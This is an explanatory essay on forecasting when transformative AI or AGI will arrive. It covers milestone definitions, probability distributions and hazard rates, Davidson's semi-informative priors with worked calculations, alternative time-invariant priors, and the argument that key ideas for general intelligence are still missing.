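# Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive, and the case for a prior that favours distant dates

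## What a forecast of AI arrival dates contains

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as matching human experts at most intellectual work or speeding up science as a whole. Published timelines differ widely. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all the work that people do remotely. At the time, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" in two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus still allowed for more than a hundred.

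The meanings of "short" and "long" have also changed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and a "long" one meant no sign of it for 30 or so. Erdil's 20 years would have counted as short then, but is now at the long end of the debate among people who work on the question.

Some of the spread in forecast arrival dates comes from disagreement about when AI will arrive. The rest arises because forecasters predict the dates of different events, or reduce a wide range of possible dates to a single year.

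### The milestones

The broadest milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sets out this idea and adds a more concrete definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a change. It could do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, or that earn more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human labour. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the change directly.

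Readers tend to underestimate how large a change this is. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. People who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something far smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) judged that AI's effects on business, and the mass surveillance that a well-funded state could already carry out, both fell far short of the same standard. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, offers a definition that is somewhat easier to check, as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and that could take over the world if its goals were at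 odds with human ones.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a milestone defined by ability, regardless of its consequences. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined it as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Other people use the term more loosely or more strictly, and Toner avoids it for that reason. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already qualify. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a stricter definition. It equates AGI with "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

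Other milestones are tied to particular kinds of work. A common one is the automation of remote work, often defined as AI that could replace people in 99% of the jobs that are now fully remote. This excludes manual labour, so it doesn't require progress in robotics. The AI Futures Project also forecasts an "automated coder", which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" comes later, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

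These events need not happen together or in a fixed order. Transformative AI could precede AGI, as Karnofsky pointed out, if systems that still lack many human abilities greatly accelerate a few important sciences. It could also arrive years after AGI if firms and governments are slow to adopt AGI. Erdil's forecasts vary widely depending on the event. He gives about 20 years for remote work, but *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports a median of 30 to 35 years or more until the US economy grows by over 5% a year. Comparing the second figure with Amodei's two or three years would exaggerate their disagreement. Survey results also depend on how the event is defined. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 poll of AI academics whose median for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

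Converting a forecast for one milestone into a forecast for another requires estimating the gap between them, which may be as uncertain as the first forecast. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, estimated the gap between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gave a 25% chance that it lasts under a year, 50% under four years and 75% under ten. On these numbers, even someone who knew the first date exactly would have a one in four chance of waiting more than a decade for the second.

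A current example is a disagreement from November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of TED-AI (AI that beats experts at everything) before 2028 at 35–65%. Their largest single piece of evidence was an estimate by the evaluator METR of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that such evidence bears on the automation of AI research but not on the step from there to TED-AI, which is the step that people with long timelines doubt. The objection seems right. It shows that METR's estimate cannot settle how long that step will take, but not that the step will be slow.

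Forecasts may also rest on different conditions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI development. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects strict regulation could accept those dates and still publish later ones. Some people are forecasting a different event. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes among the possible end points the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That moment might pass well before anyone notices large effects in the world.

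### A timeline as a probability distribution

After fixing the milestone and the conditions, a careful forecaster spreads probability over all the dates on which the milestone might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, published such a distribution for TED-AI in January 2026. He has since moved his dates earlier, but the distribution's shape is typical and illustrates the vocabulary.

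The mode is the most likely year, where the probability curve peaks. Kokotajlo's was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, so by his estimate the milestone would probably arrive later than the mode. The median is the date by which the milestone has an even chance of having arrived. Kokotajlo's was December 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The 80% interval has an 80% chance of containing the arrival date, with a 10% chance that it falls on each side. Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

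The mode comes before the median because the curve is lopsided. Arrival cannot happen in the past but could happen very late, so the curve has a long tail of dates many decades away. Each of those years has little probability, but there are so many that their combined probability is significant.

Newspapers have missed these distinctions. *AI 2027* told a story set around the year its authors then thought most likely. When Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several papers, including the *Guardian*, compared the old mode with the new model's central output and reported a long delay. But Kokotajlo's median had already been 2028 when the scenario appeared, so the real shift was smaller. The central output was a third kind of number, the date the model gives when every input is set to its median value. That date can differ considerably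 from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

Ord thinks no single year can sum up a curve like Kokotajlo's, and suggests that a policy maker who understood it would conclude something closer to "it could be next year, or it could be six presidential terms from now". Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. Forecasts with very different medians can also overlap a good deal. In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. Ord compared their full curves and found that they had the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and placed much of their probability on the same years.

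### Priors, hazard rates and trends

A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive depends partly on a prior, the probabilities the forecaster starts from before considering specific evidence about current AI systems. A prior often rests on a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question to supply a base rate.

Choosing the class is a matter of judgement, and the choice can affect the forecast more than everything else combined. Karnofsky observed that the past 10,000 years or so contain two transitions of the relevant size, the agricultural revolution and, within the last 300 years, the industrial revolution. Karnofsky wanted only to show that such transitions are not unheard of. Someone who used them to calculate a base rate would get one transition per 5,000 years by counting over the whole period, but one per 300 years, a rate about 17 times higher, by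 counting over only the last 300.

Forecasters often express a prior as a hazard rate: the probability that the milestone arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of getting through n years without the milestone is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of arrival within n years is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With a constant hazard of 2% a year, the chance of ten years without arrival is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, which leaves about an 18% chance of arrival within the decade. The median arrival time is about 34 years, when 0.98ⁿ falls to one half. The 80% interval runs from roughly 5 years to 114.

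On this simple curve, the most likely single year for arrival is always the next one, because arrival in any later year requires every year before it to have passed without success. So a forecaster can hold a prior that favours distant dates and still think next year is more likely than any other single year. The median also stays the same distance away, so after ten years without success it is still 34 years off. Many forecasters prefer a hazard that changes, falling as failures accumulate or rising as research effort grows.

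Kokotajlo's distribution also has a hazard rate, although he did not present it that way. Ord divided the probability by US presidential term, and from those figures one can calculate the chance of arrival in each term, given no earlier arrival.

| Period | Share of the probability | Chance of arrival if it has not come before | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 10% |
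| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | about 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% | about 10% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | – | lower |

Kokotajlo's hazard, the chance that TED-AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, rises and then falls, which gives his forecast its long tail. If TED-AI had not arrived by 2033, he would give it a lower chance of arriving in each following year than in the years just before, presumably because a long wait would suggest that the approach had run into an unexpected obstacle.

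In trend extrapolation, the forecaster takes a measured series, estimates its growth rate and extends it until it reaches a threshold that stands for the milestone. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* applies this method to the automated coder. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and a threshold of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the update derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date moves to late 2027.

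The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are uncertain. Engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, growth may speed up or slow down, and nobody has observed the threshold. Even a perfect extrapolation of this series would only give a date for the automated coder, not for transformative AI.

### Why ignorance might favour distant dates

Nobody has a complete list of the steps between today's systems and AGI. One argument is that a forecaster who cannot name the missing discoveries has no grounds for thinking they are close, and should fall back on the general record of hard research, in which most goals take decades. But an unknown path could also be short, so ignorance might instead be a reason to spread the probability more widely in both directions. It is also unclear how a fast measured trend should change the forecast, since it might show that little remains to be discovered, or it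 might track abilities that were never the obstacle.

Davidson built a prior from research effort and past technologies, with a central estimate of about 8% for AGI by 2036. Some researchers claim more specifically that current methods lack ideas no one has had yet. Others expect practical problems, such as the difficulty of collecting data outside AI research, to slow progress before AGI arrives. Lifland and colleagues give most weight to measured trends and to AI speeding up its own development. Ord argues that because well-informed people still disagree, the distribution should be broad and include both early and late dates. A forecaster can also start from a prior like Davidson's and update it on the trends, though people may disagree about how much to update.

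## The prior drawn from the record of hard research projects

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most accounts treat as the start of AI research. Once a year the forecaster learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that AGI still doesn't exist, but hears nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036.

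Davidson deliberately leaves out the details of AI, because a forecast built on them needs a judgement about which steps remain and how long each will take, and that judgement may be wrong. The isolated forecaster has only the general record of ambitious research and the length of the wait so far, which is enough for a prior. The year 2036 comes from Karnofsky, who in 2016 gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

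### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed the problem of someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on every day so far, and who wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, Bayes' rule then gives the next trial a probability of success of

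(s + 1)/(n + 2)

It is as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before the record began. These two imaginary observations keep the observer from being certain after two sunrises and leave some chance of an event that has never happened.

Applied to AGI, with each year since 1956 as a trial, the record at the end of 2020 was 64 failures and no successes. Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI in 2021 at 1/66. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

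65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956 with no failures on record, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance (1 − 1/11) within the first ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and people could have known this in 1956. The failures since then have lowered the rule's estimate, but it is still too high because past failures are the only reason for doubt it includes. Davidson's later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, gives two more examples of this fault. At the start of 1950, just after a second country had acquired the bomb, the rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war that year. In 2003, it would have given the same chance that the Gherkin, a newly finished London tower, would collapse within a year.

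*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* traces the problem to the assumption that all values of p are equally likely. Under that assumption, the chance of success is as likely to fall between 0 and 0.0001 as between 0.3456 and 0.3457. But many processes rarely succeed, so very low values deserve more weight.

The figure for the early years also depends on the unit of time. The 91% becomes 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month, although nothing about AI research has changed.

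### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's calculation but lets the forecaster choose four things:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial would have produced AGI. It expresses how hard the problem looked before anyone had tried. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes sets how slowly the forecaster loses confidence as failures pile up. Laplace's value is 1.
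- The start date is the point from which failures count. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- A trial may be a calendar year, as in this section, or a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power.

To combine them, Davidson replaces Laplace's flat assumption about p with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. These numbers work like counts of imaginary successes and imaginary failures. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of virtual successes as v. There are then v(N − 1) imaginary failures, so that successes make up 1/N of the imaginary record. After n real failures, the share of successes is v/(vN + n). Dividing top and bottom by v gives the expected chance that the next trial succeeds:

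E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

N is the difficulty the forecaster expected at the start, and n/v is the amount the failures have added to that estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1.

If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of work then fail, the chance of success in the next year drops to 1/600 with v = 0.1, to 1/150 with v = 1, and to 1/105 with v = 10. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 much too large, because 50 failures are no great surprise to someone who expected a 1% chance each year. The drop to 1/105 seems too small to him. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1. With v = 1, a first-trial probability of 1/N conveniently means an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials.

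The choice of time unit also stops mattering much. A forecaster might decide that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years of effort and choose N to match. Switching from years to months then gives twelve times as many trials, each with a correspondingly lower chance of success.

Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300. With N = 300, n = 64 and v = 1, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/364, so the chance of failure is 363/364. The chance of failure in 2022, given failure in 2021, is 364/365. Multiplying through to 2036, everything cancels except 363/379, or 0.958. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 4.2%, about a fifth of Laplace's figure. When v = 1, the same cancelling gives a short formula for the chance of success within the next m years:

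m/(N + n + m − 1)

At the end of 2026 there have been 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. The formula gives 10/379, or about 2.6%, and Laplace's rule gives 10/81, or about 12%. The fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes almost entirely from having fewer years left, since the chance for the next single year has fallen only from 1/364 to 1/370.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2026 | Years from the end of 2026 to an even chance |
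|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 71 |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 119 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 169 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 369 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1,069 |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3,069 |

With calendar years as trials, the central setting puts the median date for AGI near the end of the 24th century. Few AI forecasters put it anywhere near that late. The estimate shows how strongly the record of research favours distant dates when no information about AI itself is included.

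### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input, and no data measure it directly. Davidson uses four reference classes to limit or estimate it.

The class with the most weight is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. AGI fits well because it has been a central aim of the field from the beginning and most experts think it is possible in principle. Davidson lists 11 such efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years. Open Philanthropy's summary of the report gives examples of how quickly science can move. Physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930, but had built an atom bomb by 1945. No one had achieved sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine before 1900, but people had landed on the moon by 1969.

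Taken at face value, a median of 75 years would mean a first-trial probability of 1/76, and about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 as seen from 2020. But the list contains only successes, leaving out projects that failed or are still going, and AGI may be harder than most of the achievements on it. Davidson's cautious estimate for this class is therefore 1/300, which corresponds to a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years. This correction for missing failures does more to push the forecast later than the 75-year median does, and it rests on judgement because nobody has compiled a full list of comparable projects that includes the failures.

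Transformative technologies form another class. If AGI would change work and society as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, it can't be more likely in a given year than the arrival of some development of that size. Two such events in 10,000 years suggest a tiny annual chance, but, as the previous section showed, the rate depends heavily on the period counted. Davidson therefore assumes that the chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which gives recent years far more weight than ancient ones. With two past transformations, the estimates of the chance in 1957 run from 1/40 to 1/130, and Davidson treats them as upper bounds for AGI. He gives the class only some weight because it contains just two cases.

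A third constraint checks the method against the many other world-changing technologies that scientists are trying to build, since the same reasoning should apply to them. Davidson supposes there were ten in 2020. If each had a high first-trial probability, the prior would predict implausibly many breakthroughs per decade. If we expect fewer than 0.5 breakthroughs in ten years, the first-trial probability must be below 1/100, and if we expect fewer than 0.25, it must be below 1/300. Davidson puts very little trust in the exact numbers.

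The best data concern mathematics. AI Impacts, a research group, studied how long notable conjectures had stayed open, using a sample not explicitly selected for difficulty. It found that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of work. AGI might resemble a conjecture if it depends on one deep insight. Davidson doubts the resemblance and considers this reference class the least informative.

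| Reference class | First-trial probability | Implied chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4%; 12% | Most informative |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
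| Other major technologies in pursuit in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 9%, or below 4% | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | Least informative |

Davidson combined these informally and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of about 1/300, "perhaps higher". The range corresponds to a probability of 1.5% to 9% by 2036.

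The report's headline figure is higher, at about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. Davidson averaged several versions of the prior to reach it, including versions that count trials in researchers or computing power, which were both growing fast. The average also gives a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. The 1% figure comes from cautious settings throughout, such as a first-trial probability of 1/1000, and the 18% figure comes from optimistic ones. The central estimate reaches only 20% by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an outside explanation of the report, adds that the same estimate gives a 10% chance by about 2044 and a median after 2100.

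These figures also fall as time passes without AGI. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6%.

### How much seventy years of failure should count

Davidson's formula shows that a familiar argument for distant dates, that researchers have been trying and failing to build AGI since the 1950s, is weaker than it sounds.

Davidson draws an analogy with a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If the traveller initially put the chance of rain each day at 1/2, the estimate falls to 1/12. If the initial estimate was 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because someone who already thought rain unlikely would expect ten dry days.

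The same is true of AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/370. A forecaster who ignored all seventy years would give a 3.2% chance of AGI in the next ten years, against 2.6% for one who counted every year. Failure lowers optimistic starting probabilities far more, with Laplace's 1/2 falling to 1/72 over the same period.

Davidson concludes that, as of 2020, the failure to build AGI tended to rule out probabilities above 15% for AGI by 2036, but could not justify one below 5%. Anyone who wanted to go lower needed another reason, such as a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take many hundreds of years, or evidence about AI systems that the prior leaves out.

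Perhaps the count should begin much earlier, say in 5000 BC, since people have tried to save themselves work for as long as there have been societies. Counting every year equally then cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whichever first-trial probability one picks from Davidson's range. But this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to one in the 20th century. Davidson weighted the years by population, by economic growth and by technological progress, for which he used French income per person. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then amount to between 139 and 220 modern years, and even Laplace's rule still gives a 5% to 7% chance of AGI by 2036. A late start has a modest effect too. Some would begin in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable to someone with a billion dollars. That raises the central estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%.

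The conclusion depends on the number of virtual successes, v. A forecaster who thought in 1956 that AGI would be either very easy or extremely hard should learn a lot from the first decades without AGI, because they would nearly rule out the easy case. This view corresponds to a low v. With v = 0.1 and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2%, not 8.9%. Davidson accepts that such a large update would make sense for someone with that belief, but sees nothing in the isolated forecaster's evidence to support the belief.

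Allowing that AGI may be impossible has a similar effect, and it can leave a forecaster who initially expected AGI sooner with a lower probability of it arriving in the next few years. Suppose a forecaster begins with a 20% weight on impossibility and, for the remaining 80%, a first-trial probability of 1/10. By 2020 the weight on impossibility had risen to 67%, because such a long wait was unlikely if AGI was possible and had that first-trial probability. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.9%. A more cautious first-trial probability of 1/50 gives 7.9%.

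### Priors that use only the length of the wait

Some forecasters prefer not to choose a first-trial probability at all. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, repair the dependence on time units without adding any information about the subject. Their example concerns two seismologists who have recorded ten years without an earthquake and want the chance of ten more. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other counts years and gets 11/21. Dividing time ever more finely brings the answer down towards 1/2. In general, after T years without a success, the chance of none in the next t years is

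(1 + t/T)⁻¹

For AGI at the end of 2026, T is 70 and t is 10. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 12.5%, almost exactly what Laplace's rule gives with years as trials. The repair therefore removes the arbitrary unit, but the estimate is still optimistic. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their rule is a poor guide where there is good reason to expect a long wait, and they point to semi-informative priors as the better method in such cases.

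The physicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula by assuming that an observer sees a process at a random moment in its total life. There is then an even chance that the process is more than half over, in which case it will last no longer than it has lasted so far. For AGI research this would mean a median wait of another 70 years. The assumption is open to doubt because many more people ask about AGI now than did in 1960. If their number keeps growing until AGI arrives, a randomly chosen one of them probably lives near the end of the wait, so the estimated date should be earlier. Gott's rule therefore also depends on a reference class, but of observers rather than projects.

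Fallenstein and Mennen, whose 2013 paper Davidson discusses, used a Pareto distribution, a curve with a very long tail. If T years have passed without success, the chance that the total wait will exceed x years is

(T/x)^α

where α sets how quickly the tail thins out. With α = 1 this is Gott's rule again, and with α = ½ the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2026, is 6.5%. The median further wait grows from 70 years to 210. One of their arguments for the Pareto curve was that Laplace's rule leads to it. They also argued against the familiar bell curve. Its tail thins so fast that a forecaster who used it would become more and more confident of success in the next year the longer the failures went on, even after five centuries.

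Davidson objects to how Pareto curves treat the early years. On any Pareto curve, the chance of success in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure equals the chance of success in the next year after one year of failure. The one-year chance should be much lower, for the same reason that Laplace's 50% was too high. The objection no longer applies once a wait has lasted far longer than anyone expected at the start, because every prior in Davidson's family then comes to resemble a Pareto curve, with v in the role of α. Christianity has lasted about 2,000 years, and Davidson thinks it reasonable to expect it to last roughly as long again, since its age is the main evidence of its staying power. That reasoning doesn't suit a building that has stood for a month, because people know how long buildings last. With N = 300, AGI research at 70 years is more like the building, and the simple rules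 underestimate how much longer it will last.

### Objections to the framework

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern reviewed Davidson's report. Reviewers proposed reference classes that he had not used, including hard business problems and wild ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, cheap gold from lead and flight to the moon. The ancient ambitions would suggest a far lower first-trial probability, since flight to the moon is the only one on that list that people have achieved.

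Davidson replied that the inputs can account for the differences between such goals and AGI. People sought the philosopher's stone for centuries, so its start date should be early. No serious field is working on it today, and there is more reason to think it impossible, whereas human beings already show that general intelligence can exist. He also argued that a few imperfect reference classes are better than none.

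That is a fair defence of using reference classes, but it gives little support to the figure of 1/300. Davidson says that a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more, and describes all the supporting arguments as fairly weak. He considers values outside the range from 1/3000 to 1/50 hard to justify, and within that range the chance for 2036 varies about 24-fold. Hindsight may also have affected the choice, since anyone picking a first-trial probability in 2021 already knew that the first 64 years of attempts had failed. If that knowledge lowered the number, the calculation counts the same failures twice and gives too low a probability.

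The classes are also too coarse to separate similar milestones. "Ambitious technology" covers AGI as Davidson defines it, but would equally cover a somewhat more or less capable system. Yet changing the definition moved the median forecast of the AI academics mentioned in the previous section by almost 70 years. Davidson lists this insensitivity to the definition among the framework's weaknesses.

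Another objection is that there never was a meaningful first trial. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because the machines were too weak and the methods did not exist. Each year's work also builds on the last, so the years are unlike repeated throws of a die. One commenter on Davidson's later post made the same objection to Laplace's rule and argued that improving technology should make AGI more likely over time. When trials are calendar years, the chance for each year in Davidson's prior can only fall.

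Davidson concedes that the assumption is false but denies that it matters much. A forecaster can begin the count later, say in 1966, to skip the years when success was impossible. After a few decades, models that require several steps also give an annual chance within a factor of two of the simple model's, provided they make no assumption about how many steps are left. The forecaster can even do without the "trials" by treating the calculation as a way to draw a probability curve over the total time AGI will take, and then asking whether the curve looks sensible. This reply works for the isolated forecaster, who doesn't know how many steps remain, but it doesn't help someone who believes that several hard steps are still ahead, or that only one is. Much of the disagreement about AI is between people who hold such beliefs.

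Critics most often object that the prior ignores how good AI systems are. Davidson agrees that it does, and says that for some people this is the most important evidence available. The omission follows from the thought experiment, and he never offered the 8% as a final forecast. In 2021 he thought the omission made the near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI and could not come close to, for example, running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research. By the end of 2026, AI systems have become good enough at research for METR to estimate how much they speed up the work at Anthropic. The evidence the prior leaves out now seems more likely to raise the probability for 2036 than to lower it.

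## The case that unknown ideas are still missing

Davidson's isolated forecaster cannot say how many steps remain before AGI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk, thinks people who follow AI closely can't say either. They know far more about AI systems than the isolated forecaster, but Benson-Tilsen sees little evidence in those systems that researchers have found most of the basic ideas general intelligence requires.

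In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen defines AGI as AI that would change the world the way humans have, by working out how to work things out and then using what it learned to build powerful tools. By this definition, AI could do a great deal of ordinary work without being AGI. In a later comment, he wrote that he would be surprised if AI did not eliminate millions of jobs within ten years. His dates for AGI therefore can't be compared directly with forecasts of when remote work will be automated.

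### Ideas as the bottleneck

Benson-Tilsen expects the first AGI to combine a set of ideas on the level of universal computation, search, probability distributions, or gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors). Finding such ideas takes unusually original thinkers, and many can be found only after others. He believes, without great confidence, that the set is still incomplete, and says he has almost no idea how much is missing.

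If Benson-Tilsen is right that ideas are still missing, money and computing power produce less progress than they seem to. Carl Shulman has argued that AGI is unusually likely to arrive in these years because the inputs to AI research are growing so fast. Benson-Tilsen replies that this argument works only if all the necessary inputs are growing. The supply of original thinking about intelligence has grown much less than computing power. Many new researchers work on variations of existing ideas, and adding people barely speeds up work whose steps must be done in order.

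He gave a more formal version in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a July 2025 dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. It runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A computer does not contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel is not by default a bridge. Before looking at the evidence, then, one should expect AGI to be a long way off.
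3. There is no strong evidence that researchers now have all or most of the ideas.
4. A forecaster should therefore remain fairly uninformed about the date, with some shift towards earlier ones.
5. An uninformed forecaster spreads the probability over a long period.

Demski objected to the second step because the same reasoning would seem to show that bridges were always a long way off, yet a bridge becomes much more likely once people are trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but answered that knowing people are trying isn't enough to predict when the first bridge will stand. To predict "a few years", one would want to have seen the core elements working already.

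The third step matters most. In 2025 Benson-Tilsen supported it with three observations about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They did badly on truly novel tasks, they needed far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and a human who knew as much as an LLM could do much more with the knowledge. The first observation has been weaker since 2026, when AI systems solved long-open mathematical problems. He also thinks that people who saw LLMs converse fluently were right to raise their estimate of the machines, but should also have lowered their estimate of how much general intelligence conversation takes.

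The fourth and fifth steps support a wide spread of dates more clearly than they support late ones.

Benson-Tilsen reluctantly gives numbers, which he stresses are rough guesses. In mid-2023 he put the chance of AGI at 3% to 10% within the next 10 to 15 years, with a further 40% to 45% over the following 45 years or so. His median was around 2075, with a long tail in case AGI is extremely hard, civilisation collapses, or countries agree not to build it. The 3% to 10% already accounts for the chance that his view of ideas is wrong. He would have put the median later if he had expected funding to run out, but he thought LLMs would probably earn too much for that.

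He has not substantially revised these figures. In a comment written after December 2024, he said he still held basically the same view. In the discussion after the 2025 dialogue, he put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at about 0.5% to 1%, and in 2026 he put the chance within five or ten years at around 5%. The later numbers look lower mainly because they cover shorter periods.

### "No blockers" and "we just need X"

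People who expect AGI soon often say that researchers have removed the obstacles that held back earlier systems, and that AGI could now arrive at any time. Benson-Tilsen replies that a bridge holds weight only if somebody has worked out how to carry the load, and that the absence of obstacles isn't enough.

He considers several things that do succeed once nobody is blocking them. Kokotajlo had pointed out to him that animal breeders get results without understanding how their animals work. But breeders select from a stock of genes that evolution has refined over a very long time, and AI researchers have no comparable stock of working minds. If they were modifying detailed simulations of human brains, he would expect AGI substantially sooner. An engineer can also assume that a new variant of a familiar device will work unless a specific flaw turns up, because earlier devices have settled most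 of the details. AGI researchers have no such experience to rely on, because nobody has built an AGI.

With so many people in the market trying, somebody may find whatever is missing. Benson-Tilsen accepts this as a reason to expect progress, but not as a reason to think that the understanding already exists. That would mistakenly count ideas people are expected to have later as ideas researchers have now.

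Some people also believe that AI needs only one more component, such as memory, continual learning, or self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go through self-play, which also gives a system an unlimited supply of new training material. But the play through which children learn has a much richer structure than a board game against oneself, so AlphaZero's success doesn't show that self-play is solved or that applying it more widely will lead to AGI. A method can belong to a powerful category and still be a weak member of it, so a paper that achieves "memory" or "self-play" may have achieved only a small part of what people imagined when they said that AI needed it.

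He responds similarly to people who cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computing power have beaten methods built on human expertise. He replies that researchers still have to find those general methods.

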